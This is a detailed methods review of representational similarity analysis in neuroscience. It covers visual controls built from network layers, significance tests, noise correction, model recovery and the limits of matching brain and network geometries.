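Some controls create a correlation where none existed. People's similarity judgments may depend both on activity in a visual region and on knowledge stored elsewhere. If the region's distances were uncorrelated with distances in meaning, but both correlated at 0.50 with the judgments, controlling for the judgments would give a partial correlation between region and meaning of −0.25 / 0.75 = −0.33. Wysocki, Lawson and Rhemtulla (2022), in *Statistical Control Requires Causal Justification*, warn that an unsuitable control can leave an estimate more biased than no control at all.

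### Network layers as visual controls

Vision networks are convenient controls for appearance because they can process any photograph, but their late layers may also carry category information. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models* compared network layers with people's descriptions of objects. Early layers mostly reflected contour and colour, while later layers mostly reflected object parts. The final layers, which combine information from the whole image, most strongly reflected categories.

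Despite this, studies sometimes describe late layers as visual or even low-level. *Perceptual and conceptual processing of visual objects across the adult lifespan* used a "visual" measure that combined layers 2 to 7 of AlexNet, including two of those final layers. If controlling for this measure removes an effect of meaning, the effect may have been visual, or the late layers may have contained the same information about meaning.

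Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication*, tested whether the concepts their network had learned matched activity in the ventral visual cortex. To control for what they called low-level visual features, they used the 2,048 features that ResNet50, an image-recognition network, computes just before it assigns a category. The partial correlation for the concepts was 0.04, but ResNet50 correlated with the region at only 0.007, so controlling for it could hardly have lowered the result. The control probably removed little information about meaning, but it did not test whether contrast, edges or other simple properties explained the match.

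A very strict control can still be useful. *A neural mechanism for contextualizing fragmented inputs during naturalistic vision* removed the contribution of every layer it had extracted from an object-recognition network before testing its own hypothesis. A hypothesis that survives such a control gains considerable support, but one that fails may still be correct, because the network could have learned the same information.

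### Overlap as a clue to mechanism

Variance that a candidate shares with a network is not necessarily evidence against the candidate. In *Computational mechanisms underlying cortical responses to the affordance properties of visual scenes*, Bonner and Epstein (2018) tested whether the OPA, one of the scene regions that Groen and colleagues studied, represents where a person can walk. Sixteen people in a scanner viewed 50 photographs of indoor scenes, and a separate group traced the path they would take through each scene. The differences between these paths formed the candidate.

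The researchers compared the path candidate with a network trained to name types of scene, such as kitchens. The network had no training on paths, but its fifth layer fitted both the path candidate and the OPA better than its other layers did. This layer could account for over half of the variance that the path candidate explained in the OPA.

Bonner and Epstein proposed that the network shows how the brain could work out paths from an image. If the OPA represents paths, it would have to extract them from visual features, so some overlap between the two is to be expected. A researcher using the network as a visual control might instead conclude that appearance explains most of the effect of paths.

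They then altered the network's input images. When the images kept only fine detail, or only horizontal and vertical edges, the network's distances still explained over half of the variance they had explained originally. With only coarse detail, or only diagonal edges, the distances explained much less. A narrow strip near the bottom of the image was enough to retain about 70% of the variance that the network explained in the OPA.

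Other researchers had suggested that scene regions simply respond more strongly to fine detail and certain edges. Bonner and Epstein argue that the regions may respond this way because such features help the brain work out the layout of a scene. To support this, they selected 50 units from the fifth layer that fitted both the OPA and the path candidate well. These units classified natural landscapes as easy or hard to move through with 90% accuracy, better than about 99% of random sets of 50 units from the same layer.

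This shows that the network's features contain information about movement, but not that the OPA uses them to guide movement. The overlap would look the same if paths and room layout were merely correlated in the 50 photographs. Groen and colleagues found that functions uniquely explained only a tiny part of the variance in this region, but that result is open to a similar doubt, because the late network layer they used may itself carry information about functions.

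### What people's labels add to a network

Controlling for a network trained on categories does not always remove the effect of human labels. In *Deep neural networks and visuo-semantic models explain complementary components* (2023), Jozwik, Kietzmann and colleagues compared how well two such networks and a set of human labels explained magnetic recordings of brain activity in 15 people. The labels from Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and Mur's 2016 study covered 92 pictures, and the researchers used 119 for features and 110 for categories. They fitted each model to 84 pictures and tested it on the other eight, so having more labels than network layers gave no automatic advantage.

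In early visual areas, both the networks and the labels explained unique variance, but the networks explained more between 66 and 128 milliseconds after a picture appeared. In intermediate areas, the two did not differ significantly. In higher-level areas, only the labels explained unique variance, during most of the period from 104 to 640 milliseconds.

The networks therefore did not capture everything the labels described, but what they missed need not be meaning. When Jozwik and colleagues divided the labels into smaller groups, object parts and basic categories each explained unique variance in the higher-level areas. Parts such as eyes and wheels are visible, so some of the labels' advantage may come from visual features that the networks capture poorly. Controlling for the networks can thus leave in some of the effect of appearance, even while it removes some of the effect of meaning.

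### Using several versions of a control

No single layer is a clean measure of appearance, so it makes sense to repeat the analysis with different layers. *High-level visual prediction errors in early visual cortex* used layer 2 of AlexNet for low-level features and layer 8 for high-level ones, and averaged the distances from ten copies of the network. It also included layer 8 of an untrained copy, which has the same architecture but has learned no categories, so it shows how much of a result could come from the architecture and the pictures alone.

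Marrazzo and colleagues tried four visual controls one at a time. In the lateral region of visual cortex, controlling for the late layer of CORnet-S lowered the correlation for calories the most, from 0.028 to 0.019. The correlation was 0.028 after controlling for edge filters, 0.029 for colour and 0.026 for a middle layer. The late layer may have removed more of the effect because it describes appearance better, or because it contains some information about kinds of food. The colour control is less informative because the colour candidate did not fit any brain region significantly after correction for multiple tests. Marrazzo and colleagues acknowledge that visual patterns outside their four controls could still contribute.

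An effect that survives every version of the control is more convincing than one that depends on the choice of layer. If the effect disappears when the control is contrast or raw pixels, a low-level explanation is likely. If it disappears only with a late layer, the result is ambiguous. Researchers should report all the versions they tried, because choosing one after seeing the results makes it easy to keep or remove the effect.

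### Drawing the assumed causes

Before choosing controls, a researcher can draw the assumed causes as a diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The table gives three examples for a study of how category affects activity.

| Possible control | Assumed causes | Result of controlling for it |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Photographers' choices link contrast to category; contrast → activity | Removes a confound |
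| Eyes and fur | Category → eyes and fur → activity | Removes part of the effect of category |
| Similarity judgments | Category → judgments ← activity | Can create a false correlation |

A late network layer may fit the first two rows, because it mixes information about lighting and texture with information about animal features. Subtracting the whole layer removes both kinds of information. A researcher who can measure contrast and texture separately should therefore use those measures as well.

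The diagram depends on assumptions that we cannot confirm from the similarity structures alone. Evidence for them has to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of how the photographs were taken, or an experiment that changes a picture's contrast while keeping the object the same.

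## Judging whether the difference is real

A partial correlation of 0.32 could arise by chance, and standard tests use the number of independent observations to calculate how likely that is. Thirty items give 435 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent because each item appears in 29 of them. If a participant moves while looking at the tortoise, all 29 distances involving the tortoise may change together.

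*Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues, 2020) calculates how strongly the errors in different distances correlate. If the items evoke identical activity and each measurement has equal, independent noise, the measured difference between items 1 and 2 correlates at 0.5 with the difference between items 1 and 3, because both include the noise from item 1. The squared distances then correlate at 0.5² = 0.25. Distances with no item in common are uncorrelated.

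A standard test that treats pairs of items as independent can make the standard error too small or too large, depending on the candidate. One candidate might give each item a score for unusualness and add two items' scores to get their distance. With 30 items, the test would make the standard error for that candidate almost three times too small. With the same noise, it would make the standard error about 1.4 times too large for a candidate with two categories of 15 items, so no single correction factor suits both.

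### Shuffling the item labels

One solution is to shuffle the items rather than the pairs. The researcher keeps the target matrix fixed and randomly reorders the items in the candidate matrix, using the same new order for its rows and columns. Recomputing the correlation after each of thousands of shuffles shows what correlations to expect if the two matrices are unrelated. The p-value is the proportion of these correlations at least as large as the original one.

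For the snake, rope, tortoise and helmet, the category candidate has three distinct arrangements, and their correlations with the invented target are 0.89, −0.11 and −0.78. The real arrangement fits best, but the p-value is 1/3 because there are only three arrangements. With two categories of four items each, there are 35 arrangements, so the p-value could be as low as 0.029.

A significant result shows that the candidate and the target are related for these items, but not that one candidate fits better than another.

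Shuffling is less reliable when the researcher also controls for a third matrix. Ecologists call this the partial Mantel test and use it to test, for example, whether genetic differences between populations follow differences in climate after controlling for geographical distance. Guillot and Rousset (2011), in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, simulated pairs of unrelated variables that each varied smoothly across a map. With 50 sites and the smoothest variation they tried, tests designed to give 5% false positives gave 25–40%. With 200 sites, the rate reached 55%. Controlling for geographical distance did not solve the problem. In a more realistic simulation using elevations at 196 sites in Cameroon, the rate was 27.5%.

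The false positives arise because both variables vary smoothly, with similar values at nearby sites. Shuffling one variable's values among the sites destroys its smoothness as well as any link with the other variable. The shuffled correlations therefore vary too little, and a chance correlation looks significant. Regressing out geographical distance removes only a linear relationship between distances and leaves most of the smoothness in place.

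Appearance could affect a similarity analysis in the way geography affects ecological data. If objects that look alike tend to evoke similar activity and also have names of similar frequency, shuffling the labels would break up both patterns. The error rates from ecology may not apply here, because they depend on how smoothly the variables change.

*Approaches to biological species delimitation based on genetic and spatial dissimilarity* (2024) uses an alternative called the jackknife, which recalculates the partial correlation with each item left out in turn. If the partial correlation is r with all n items and r_i without item i, that item's pseudo-value is n × r − (n − 1) × r_i. For example, if the partial correlation is 0.32 with all 30 items and 0.31 without the tortoise, the tortoise's pseudo-value is 9.60 − 8.99 = 0.61. A t-test then checks whether the mean pseudo-value differs from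 zero.

### Testing the difference across participants

To compare two candidates, a researcher can calculate how well each fits every participant's matrix, subtract one fit from the other, and test whether the average difference is zero, often with a t-test. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* instead reverses the signs of randomly chosen participants' values 10,000 times and compares the real average with the resulting averages.

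If separate tests find that candidate A is significant and candidate B is not, that doesn't show that A fits better than B. Suppose that 20 participants have an average correlation of 0.10 with A and 0.08 with B, both with a standard deviation of 0.20. The t-values are 2.24 for A (p = 0.04) and 1.79 for B (p = 0.09). If participants' correlations with A and with B are themselves correlated at 0.5, the difference of 0.02 has a t-value of 0.45 (p = 0.66).

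The opposite can also happen. If the scores correlate at 0.98, the difference between A and B varies much less across participants, and the same average difference of 0.02 gives t = 2.24. Separate tests cannot distinguish these cases because they ignore how the two scores vary together.

A test across participants supports a conclusion about new participants who see the same items. That can be enough in a study of how the brain represents movements of the five fingers, because the items already include every finger. But a researcher who shows 30 photographs usually wants to generalise to animals and objects beyond those in the photographs.

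### Resampling participants and items

Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, developed a test that covers both new participants and new items. It uses the bootstrap, which imitates repeating an experiment by drawing new samples from the existing data:

1. Draw 30 items at random from the original 30, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
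2. Draw the participants in the same way.
3. Build the target and candidate matrices for this sample. Exclude the distance between an item and its own copy, which is zero in every matrix and would make every candidate look better.
4. Calculate the difference in fit between the two candidates.
5. Repeat this many times and measure how much the difference varies.

Resampling participants and items at once overstates the uncertainty because it counts measurement noise three times. Suppose that in real repetitions of an experiment, the choice of participants contributes a variance of 1, the choice of items 4 and measurement noise 2, for a total of 7. Resampling only participants gives 1 + 2 = 3, and resampling only items gives 4 + 2 = 6. Resampling both gives 1 + 4 + 3 × 2 = 11. Schütt and colleagues remove the excess by doubling the sum of the first two estimates and subtracting the third, which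 gives 2 × (3 + 6) − 11 = 7. Their full formula also adjusts for small samples.

Simulations measured false positives using pairs of candidates that fitted equally well. In one set, the fits were equal for the exact items in the experiment. In another, they were equal across 1,000 items, from which each experiment used a random selection. The tests had a nominal false-positive rate of 5%.

| Test | Equal fit on the items used | Equal fit across 1,000 items |
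|---|---|---|
| t-test across participants | About 5% | Up to 60% |
| Corrected resampling of participants and items | Below 1% | Below 5% |

The rate was 60% with 40 participants and lower with fewer. A random selection of items will usually favour one candidate slightly. More participants let you measure this accidental advantage more precisely, but they don't show that it would disappear with other items.

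Schütt and colleagues also simulated brain scans from the layers of AlexNet and tested which layer had produced each dataset. With the corrected method, a wrong layer significantly outperformed the true one in only 0.3% of simulations. The uncertainty estimates were accurate with at least 20 participants and 40 items.

To test this on real data, they used scans of five people who had each viewed 50 photographs 35 times, and recordings from the visual cortex of mice that had viewed 118 scenes. They treated each full dataset as the population and drew smaller experiments from it. In the scans, the estimated uncertainty approached the true value as the number of photographs increased. Five people were too few to test resampling across participants, so only the mouse recordings could be used for that. In those recordings, the corrected method was accurate with 40 scenes, while the uncorrected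 method overstated the uncertainty. These checks support the uncertainty estimates but do not measure false positives, because no two brain areas fitted the data equally well.

A reviewer worried that tests with such low false-positive rates would miss real effects. Schütt and colleagues replied that the less cautious tests fail once the choice of items matters, and that their correction misses fewer effects than the earlier way of resampling both subjects and items. They accepted that another method might detect more effects.

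The bootstrap assumes that the items are a random sample of the kind of item the conclusion is about. Animals chosen because they resemble ropes or helmets are not a random sample of animals, so resampling them supports conclusions only about similarly unusual animals. The researcher must also resample whole objects when there are several photographs of each. Proklova and colleagues used four photographs of each of 16 objects, and resampling the 64 photographs as if they were independent would understate the uncertainty about new objects.

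A good significance test also doesn't correct a biased control. In the earlier example, noisy ratings of appearance left a false partial correlation of 0.11 for meaning. Each resample would use the same ratings, so the resampled correlations would centre on roughly 0.11 instead of zero, and meaning could still appear to have a significant effect.

### Noise in the target distances

Noise also distorts the target by making identical patterns look different. Suppose one presentation of an item has a noise variance of 1 in each voxel. The average of 10 presentations has a noise variance of 0.1, so two such averages have an expected squared distance of 0.2 per voxel even if the true distance is zero. If the researcher discards half the presentations of one item, its expected squared distance from each of the others rises to 0.3.

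Noise that adds the same amount to every distance doesn't change the correlation between matrices, but noise that adds more to some distances than to others does. Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated four items whose true responses were identical. The noise correlated at 0.15 between neighbouring items, as it might if the items always appeared in the same order. One candidate structure grouped item 1 with 2 and item 3 with 4, while the other grouped 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Although there was no real structure, the first candidate fit better about 77% of the time.

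Cross-validated distances avoid this bias. The researcher measures the difference between two items in one scanner run, multiplies it by the difference in another run, voxel by voxel, and averages the products. If the noise in the two runs is independent, it cancels on average, so the estimates average zero when the true distance is zero, though individual estimates can be negative. Diedrichsen and colleagues found that with these distances, each candidate won half the time in the simulation.

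Cross-validation makes the distance estimate less precise. When the true distance is zero, its variance is twice that of the ordinary estimate with two runs, but only 14% higher with eight. Cross-validated distances have a meaningful zero, so researchers can compare matrices with cosine similarity, which is like a correlation but does not subtract the means.

Whitening deals with the related errors described at the start of this section. Let d be the list of measured distances, m the candidate's distances, and V the matrix of variances and covariances of the errors in d:

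whitened similarity = dᵀV⁻¹m / √[(dᵀV⁻¹d)(mᵀV⁻¹m)]

Whitening gives less weight to features of the geometry that have large errors. With 40 items, for instance, the error variance is 40 times as large in the direction where all distances rise and fall together as in most other directions. In simulations by Diedrichsen and colleagues, whitening often improved the choice between candidates and never made it worse. Because the resulting values can be close to 1 for most candidates, the researchers suggest comparing them with the value for a baseline that places all items equally far apart.

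A different correction, multivariate noise normalisation, adjusts for noise that voxels share. Schütt and colleagues found that it sometimes helped to distinguish candidates and never hurt. But Ritchie, Lee Masson and colleagues (2021), in *The unreliable influence of multivariate noise normalization*, tested it on three sets of brain scans and found that its effect on reliability varied greatly. They advise against adding such steps by default. Researchers can check whether it helps by comparing matrices from separate halves of the data, with and without the correction.

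Averaging does not remove errors that repeat across the data. For example, when a classifier's accuracy is used as the distance between categories, that accuracy may be inflated because the classifier recognises particular pictures that were also used in training. *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (2025) found that the inflation was greater for categories that were hard to distinguish, so it changed the pattern of distances in the target matrix as well as their overall level. Testing the classifier on new pictures avoids the problem.

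### Computing the noise ceiling

To calculate the noise ceiling, the researcher first rescales each participant's distances to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for ordinary correlations, or converts them to ranks for Spearman correlations. The upper bound comes from comparing each participant's matrix with the mean of everyone's matrices, and it is too high because that mean includes the participant's own noise. Leaving the participant out of the mean gives the lower bound, which is too low because the mean of the others is also noisy.

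Suppose participants share one true geometry and any two of their matrices correlate at 0.25. The true geometry would then correlate at √0.25 = 0.50 with each participant's matrix.

| Participants | Lower bound | True value | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 40 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

More participants narrow the gap without making any one person's data less noisy. A candidate significantly below the lower bound leaves some consistent structure unexplained. One that is not significantly below it may be correct, or the data may be too noisy to reveal what it misses.

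### Similarity created by timing

A high noise ceiling does not guarantee that the shared structure comes from the items. If everyone saw the items in the same order, order effects could also be consistent across participants.

Brain scanners measure changes in blood flow that last for many seconds, so responses to successive items overlap. Researchers usually separate them by regression, but Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019) showed in *Representational structure or task structure* that this step can introduce false structure into the similarity matrix. *BrainIAK*, which describes a software package for analysing brain scans, explains that the problem comes from slow background fluctuations combined with overlap between the modelled responses. If animals often followed other animals, the errors in their estimated patterns would be correlated, and the region might seem to represent category.

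*A Bayesian method for reducing bias in neural representational similarity analysis* reports that the bias is especially severe when the signal is weak and the task prevents full randomisation. To reduce the bias, the method estimates the similarity structure directly from the scans, without first estimating a single pattern for each item.

Viviani (2021), in *Overcoming bias in representational similarity analysis*, treats the structure created by timing as a confound and removes it with a partial correlation. The confound's form depends on how strongly the background signal at one moment predicts the signal at the next, so Viviani estimates it from the data. The correction worked well overall in real scans, but it can fail where the fluctuations in one part of the brain differ from the general estimate, leaving a false association with the candidate structure.

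Presenting items in a different random order to each participant helps prevent timing from favouring the same candidate structure in everyone. Comparing responses only between runs also helps, because background fluctuations in separate runs are largely independent. But if every run uses the same order and the regression uses the wrong response duration, the same error will recur in each run.

### Scores for single trials

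Some experiments show each item only once, for instance to test whether the brain represents an object more clearly when the person later remembers it. *Trial-level Representational Similarity Analysis*, by researchers at Duke University, proposes a separate score for each trial. Each score is the correlation between one row of the target matrix and the same row of the candidate. For the invented target, the category scores would be 0.94 for the snake, 0.97 for the rope, 0.92 for the tortoise and 0.80 for the helmet. The scores then go into a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows for variation among both participants and items.

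The editors of the journal *eLife* called the method "potentially useful" and noted that it was more sensitive than older versions of RSA. The reviewers objected that the distance between snake and rope contributes to both items' scores, so the scores are not independent, although one reviewer acknowledged that this did not seem to increase false positives in the simulations. They also objected that correlating rows tests something different from correlating whole matrices, which might explain some of the apparent gain in sensitivity.

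The same reviewer argued that the comparison with "classical" RSA left out cross-validated distances and resampling of items, which already address many of the problems the trial-level method was meant to solve. Cross-validated distances require at least two measurements of each item. With only one, the researcher cannot separate noise from a real response that the candidate fails to predict. The trial-level method in effect assumes that the candidate is correct and treats any mismatch as noise, so it is poorly suited to deciding which candidate is correct.

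## How often the methods find the right answer

Model recovery measures how often an analysis picks the correct candidate. It uses simulated data because nobody knows which candidate is correct for real recordings. The researcher generates responses from one candidate, adds noise, runs the analysis as if the data were real, and checks whether it picks that candidate. The recovery rate is the proportion of correct choices over many repetitions.

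### Regression and RSA on the same data

When every item has a list of features, a researcher can either predict the responses from the features by regression or use RSA to compare distances between items. *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) compared the two methods on simulated responses to 200 items. Each item had 20 features and a single number as its response. Ten features contributed equally to the response and the other ten had no effect. The responses were so noisy that even the correct features explained only about 22% of the variation.

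The rival list was the same as the correct one, except that random numbers replaced five of the ten features that mattered. These numbers kept the original correlations between features, so the rival still contained some of the right information. Over 1,000 repetitions, the researchers counted how often each method gave the correct list the better score, which would happen half the time by chance.

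| Source of the responses | Regression | RSA, Pearson | RSA, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of features | 94.2% | 91.6% | 85.3% |
| Distances between items | 97.1% | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| Distances, with extremes compressed | 95.9% | 99.0% | 99.3% |

For the last two rows, the researchers placed the items along a line, preserving the distances between them as well as possible, and used each item's position as its response. RSA's lead over regression was significant only in the last row. In the first row, regression's lead was significant over Spearman RSA but not Pearson RSA.

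RSA had an advantage in the last two rows because it used the distance that generated the responses, 1 minus the correlation. With straight-line distances, Pearson RSA scored only 85.4% and 83.4%. In a real experiment, researchers can't be sure of choosing the matching distance.

The rates also depend on how much the rival list differs from the correct one. Regression found the correct list 69–76% of the time when the rival had only one feature replaced, and almost always when it had ten replaced. A recovery rate of 94% therefore applies only to the particular comparison that produced it.

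### Features that have no effect

Even irrelevant features affect RSA, because every feature contributes to the distances. When Gao and colleagues raised the correlations among the ten irrelevant features from 0.2 to 0.8 without changing the responses, the accuracy of regression stayed at about 94%, while that of Pearson RSA fell from 91.6% to 76.1%.

A calculation with squared straight-line distances shows why. If ten features each have a variance of 1 and every pair correlates at r, the variance of their contribution to the distances is proportional to 10 + 90r², which is 13.6 when r is 0.2 and 67.6 when r is 0.8. If the correlation among the ten irrelevant features rises from 0.2 to 0.8 while the ten relevant ones still correlate at 0.2, the irrelevant features' share of the variation in the distances rises from half to 83%. Correlation distance, which the researchers used, should behave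 similarly.

Adding 40 irrelevant features that were independent of one another had the opposite effect. RSA's accuracy rose from 91.6% to 98.5%, while regression's fell from 94.2% to 90.0%. RSA probably improved because correlation distance subtracts each item's average across its features, and the response depended on the sum of ten of those features. Subtracting the average removes half of that sum when there are 20 features in all, but only a sixth when there are 60.

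The same weakness of correlation distance appeared in real data. Gao and colleagues tried to explain how quickly people recognised 4,026 words, using either nine measures of word frequency or nine measures of emotional tone. Earlier research had shown that frequency was a strong predictor, and every method selected it when applied to all the words. In random samples of 50 words, regression selected frequency 99.0% of the time and RSA with straight-line distances 98.2%, but RSA with correlation distances only 72.8%. A common word scores highly on all nine frequency measures, and correlation distance discards a word's overall level across the measures.

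### Simulated brain scans

Gao and colleagues also simulated scans of 121 voxels in three runs. The rival had one of the ten relevant features replaced. They included pattern component modelling (PCM), which calculates how probable the activity patterns would be under each candidate. The table gives recovery rates for 200 items and high noise.

| Method | Independent noise | Noise shared by nearby voxels |
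|---|---|---|
| PCM | 94.7% | 98.4% |
| Regression | 92.3% | 86.5% |
| RSA, correlation distance | 91.4% | 88.2% |
| RSA, cross-validated distance | 62.3% | 66.5% |
| RSA, squared straight-line distance | 63.2% | 59.8% |

Unlike regression and ordinary RSA, PCM had an estimate of the noise correlations, made from 600 measurements containing only noise. This may explain much of its lead when noise was correlated across voxels.

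Here the noise was independent between items, so it added the same amount to every distance on average and left no bias for cross-validation to correct. The low rates for cross-validated distances therefore do not weaken the case for using them, but they do show that an unbiased distance can still be poor at separating two similar candidates.

### Fitting weights to the features

Standard RSA uses a network's features as they are, so the network would fit poorly if a brain region used the same features in different proportions. Feature reweighting addresses this by choosing weights that make the network's geometry match part of the data, then testing the match on new items.

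Reweighting can also remove the difference between two candidates. Suppose networks A and B both represent shape and colour, but shape counts for more in A and colour for more in B. If s and c are the squared differences in shape and colour between two items, the squared distances are:

- network A: 9s + c
- network B: s + 9c

If a brain region's distances follow 9s + c, standard RSA correctly favours A. With adjustable weights, B fits exactly as well as A, because its shape weight can be multiplied by nine and its colour weight divided by nine.

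Gao and colleagues found that reweighting helped the wrong candidate about as much as the right one. In simulated scans with little noise, it raised the average correlation from 0.367 to 0.616 for the correct features and from 0.333 to 0.585 for the rival features, so the gap between them went from 0.034 to 0.031. With more noise, reweighting lowered the recovery rate from 75.0% to 72.2%, which was not a significant drop, or from 72.8% to 67.6% when nearby voxels shared noise, which was significant.

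### Twenty vision models and millions of choices

In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) tested a more flexible kind of reweighting, which replaces the original features with weighted sums of them. This requires p² weights for a network layer with p features, or over a million when p is 1,024.

They used an existing set of judgments in which people saw photographs of three objects and picked the odd one out. It covers 1,854 photographs and more than four million choices. The simulation had five steps:

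1. Fit one model's weights to the human choices.
2. Adjust its randomness to match people's. In the human data, a person's choice agreed with the most common choice among other people 67.8% of the time.
3. Use this model to generate artificial choices for new sets of three photographs.
4. Fit all 20 models to the artificial choices from scratch, including the one that generated them.
5. Check which model best predicts choices about photographs that the fitting did not use.

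Step 2 prevents the test from being unrealistically easy. If S_bc is the similarity of images b and c, the probability that the model picks image a as the odd one out is:

exp(S_bc / T) / [exp(S_ab / T) + exp(S_ac / T) + exp(S_bc / T)]

Suppose a dog and a cat have a similarity of 2, and each has a similarity of 1 to a bus. The model picks the bus 58% of the time when T is 1 and 79% of the time when T is 0.5. Lowering T makes the choices more consistent.

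Avitan and Golan ran 600 simulations for each amount of data, using each of 20 models to generate the data 30 times. Guessing would therefore succeed 5% of the time. With a few thousand choices, the correct model ranked first less than 20% of the time. With about 100,000, which they describe as a typical small experiment, it ranked first less than half the time. Even with 4.2 million, the rate stayed below 80%.

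Giving every model 500 features brought no improvement, so differences in the number of weights did not explain the errors. Adding ten more models lowered the rate of correct identification to about 70%. In that larger set, the winner belonged to the same one of two architecture types as the true source only 70.3% of the time.

The errors also favoured particular models. One version of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, was often selected when another model had generated the data. The models hardest to recover were those whose geometry had changed most in step 1. Fitting had made all the models' geometries more similar to the human geometry, and therefore to one another.

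### The cost of a better fit

The human judgments show why reweighting is tempting. The table gives the percentage of human choices that each of four of the models predicted. Guessing would predict 33%.

| Model | No fitting | One weight per feature | Full reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 47.8% | 55.8% | 59.6% |
| ViT-L/16 | 53.7% | 55.6% | 59.3% |
| DINOv2 | 41.3% | 52.8% | 56.5% |
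| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 36.9% | 39.9% | 50.7% |

Every model improves, but the gap between the best and worst of these four shrinks from 17 points to 9. ViT-L/16, an image classifier, scores 6 points above CLIP without fitting and level with it after full reweighting.

Avitan and Golan repeated their simulations with less flexible fitting and found that recovery improved as prediction got worse. Avoiding reweighting altogether is not a safe solution, because if people really do weight a network's features differently, a fixed comparison could reject the right network. The simulations without fitting did not test this risk, since their artificial choices also came from models without fitting. Avitan and Golan suggest restricting the fitting, for example by requiring the reweighted features to be non-negative so that they cannot cancel one another, and choosing images on which the models disagree.

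Their results come from one behavioural task, and they caution that the trade-off could be milder or more severe with brain recordings. Schütt and colleagues found a much lower error rate in their simulations, but it is not comparable because they used fixed geometries and counted only significant errors.

### Fit alone and unique contribution

A researcher may also want to know which of several candidates are present in the data. Xiang and colleagues tested two common ways to decide this in 200 simulated RSA experiments, each with 20 participants and eight runs. One is to judge each candidate by how well it fits on its own, and the other is to judge it by its unique contribution.

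When the data contained only candidate A, judging by fit alone wrongly detected other candidates as well. The researchers then added candidate D, an interaction between A and B, and generated data from D alone. Judging by unique contribution now missed D, and judging by fit alone again produced false positives.

A large crossed design shows how both errors can happen. Suppose a region gives two items similar responses only if they match in both category and shape. The correct candidate assigns 0 to those pairs and 1 to all others, and it correlates at 0.58 with the category candidate and with the shape candidate. If it correlates at 0.50 with the target, the explained variance is:

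- the correct candidate alone: 25%
- category alone: 8.3%
- shape alone: 8.3%
- category and shape together: 16.7%
- all three together: 25%

Category and shape each appear to explain something, but only their combination matters. The correct candidate's unique contribution is 25 − 16.7 = 8.3%, a third of what it explains alone, so noisy data could easily hide that contribution.

Xiang and colleagues recommend comparing every combination of candidates. In this example, the correct candidate alone does as well as all three together, so the other two are unnecessary. Xiang and colleagues found that choosing the best combination for the whole group, or averaging the combinations weighted by their probability, was more reliable than choosing separately for each participant. With four candidates there are 16 combinations, including the empty one, and each added candidate doubles the number.

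### Variance partitioning and the residual method

Even when unique variance is the right quantity to measure, the estimate depends on the method. *Comparing Variance Partitioning and the Residual Method for Interpreting Brain Recordings* (Schultheiß, Oota and colleagues, 2025) simulated responses to two sets of features with known amounts of unique variance. Variance partitioning slightly overestimated the true amount. The residual method subtracts from one set the part predicted by the other before fitting. It tended to underestimate the true amount, and by more with ridge regression than with unpenalized regression.

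The researchers then used scans of people reading stories. Features of word meaning predicted activity in the visual cortex, but the researchers assumed this effect was spurious. Controlling for the letters on the screen removed almost all of it with either method. Controlling for visual motion removed less. Variance partitioning left the smallest apparent effect of meaning, and the residual method with ridge regression left the largest.

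If meaning has no effect in the visual cortex, the residual method can therefore err in both directions. The motion control had 4,028 features, compared with 26 for letters, so it was probably harder to estimate how motion predicted the semantic features. The simulations covered only two sets of features with linear relationships, and the researchers call for tests with more sets and nonlinear relationships.

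### Matching a brain with one small patch

Recovery tests check whether an analysis can find a known source. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) asked whether two systems that use entirely different features can have the same geometry.

The researchers began with points on a plane. One system compared points by the distance between them, and the other by the angle between their directions from the origin. Clusters around (1, 8) and (8, 1) are 9.9 units and about 76 degrees apart, so both systems separate them. Clusters around (1, 1) and (8, 8) are also 9.9 units apart but lie in the same direction, so only the distance-based system separates them. The two systems' matrices correlated strongly for the first pair of clusters and weakly for the second. The researchers call the misleading match a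 mimic effect, and its dependence on the choice of items a modulation effect.

They next trained a network to name the objects in photographs from ten categories, such as dogs and ships, and measured the distances between its responses to the categories. A program then searched for ten positions in the image, one per category, until the distances between the positions correlated at more than 0.9 with the distances between the responses. If the network responded similarly to dogs and cats, the dog and cat positions would also be close together.

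The researchers added one pixel to each photograph at the position for its category and trained new networks on the altered photographs. These networks named the objects perfectly with the pixel and performed near chance without it, so they relied on it. With the pixel present, their geometry matched the ordinary network's about as well as two ordinary networks match each other. Networks trained with pixels whose positions did not follow the category distances were just as accurate, but their geometry matched the ordinary network's much less well.

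The next experiment compared networks with IT cortex in two monkeys that had viewed 3,200 images from eight categories. The researchers added a white patch of 5 × 5 pixels to the networks' copies of the images, at positions that followed the distances between categories in the monkeys' IT cortex. The networks started from random weights, with no earlier training on ordinary photographs. They matched the monkeys' geometry as well as a network trained on photographs without patches did. The comparison used averages for eight categories, which give only 28 distances, but an analysis of all 3,200 images gave similar results.

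The last experiment used the 92 photographs from Kriegeskorte and colleagues' study. The researchers placed the pixels by hand instead of fitting their positions to brain data. They tried five arrangements that followed the hierarchy of categories, with animate things in one part of the image, inanimate things in another, and faces close together. On average, the resulting networks matched human IT cortex as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs did. Networks trained with randomly placed pixels matched it significantly less well.

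### Why the usual controls would miss the patch

A researcher who did not know about the patch might control for contrast, colour and raw pixels. The patch is so small that it barely changes an image's contrast or average colour. It does change the raw pixels, but the pixel distance between two images with patches in different places is about the same whether the patches are close together or at opposite edges.

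Testing the network on new images would not help, because those images also contain the patch. Researchers also cannot counterbalance a property they have not noticed. A candidate based on the patch's position would account for the match, but only someone who already suspected the patch would build it.

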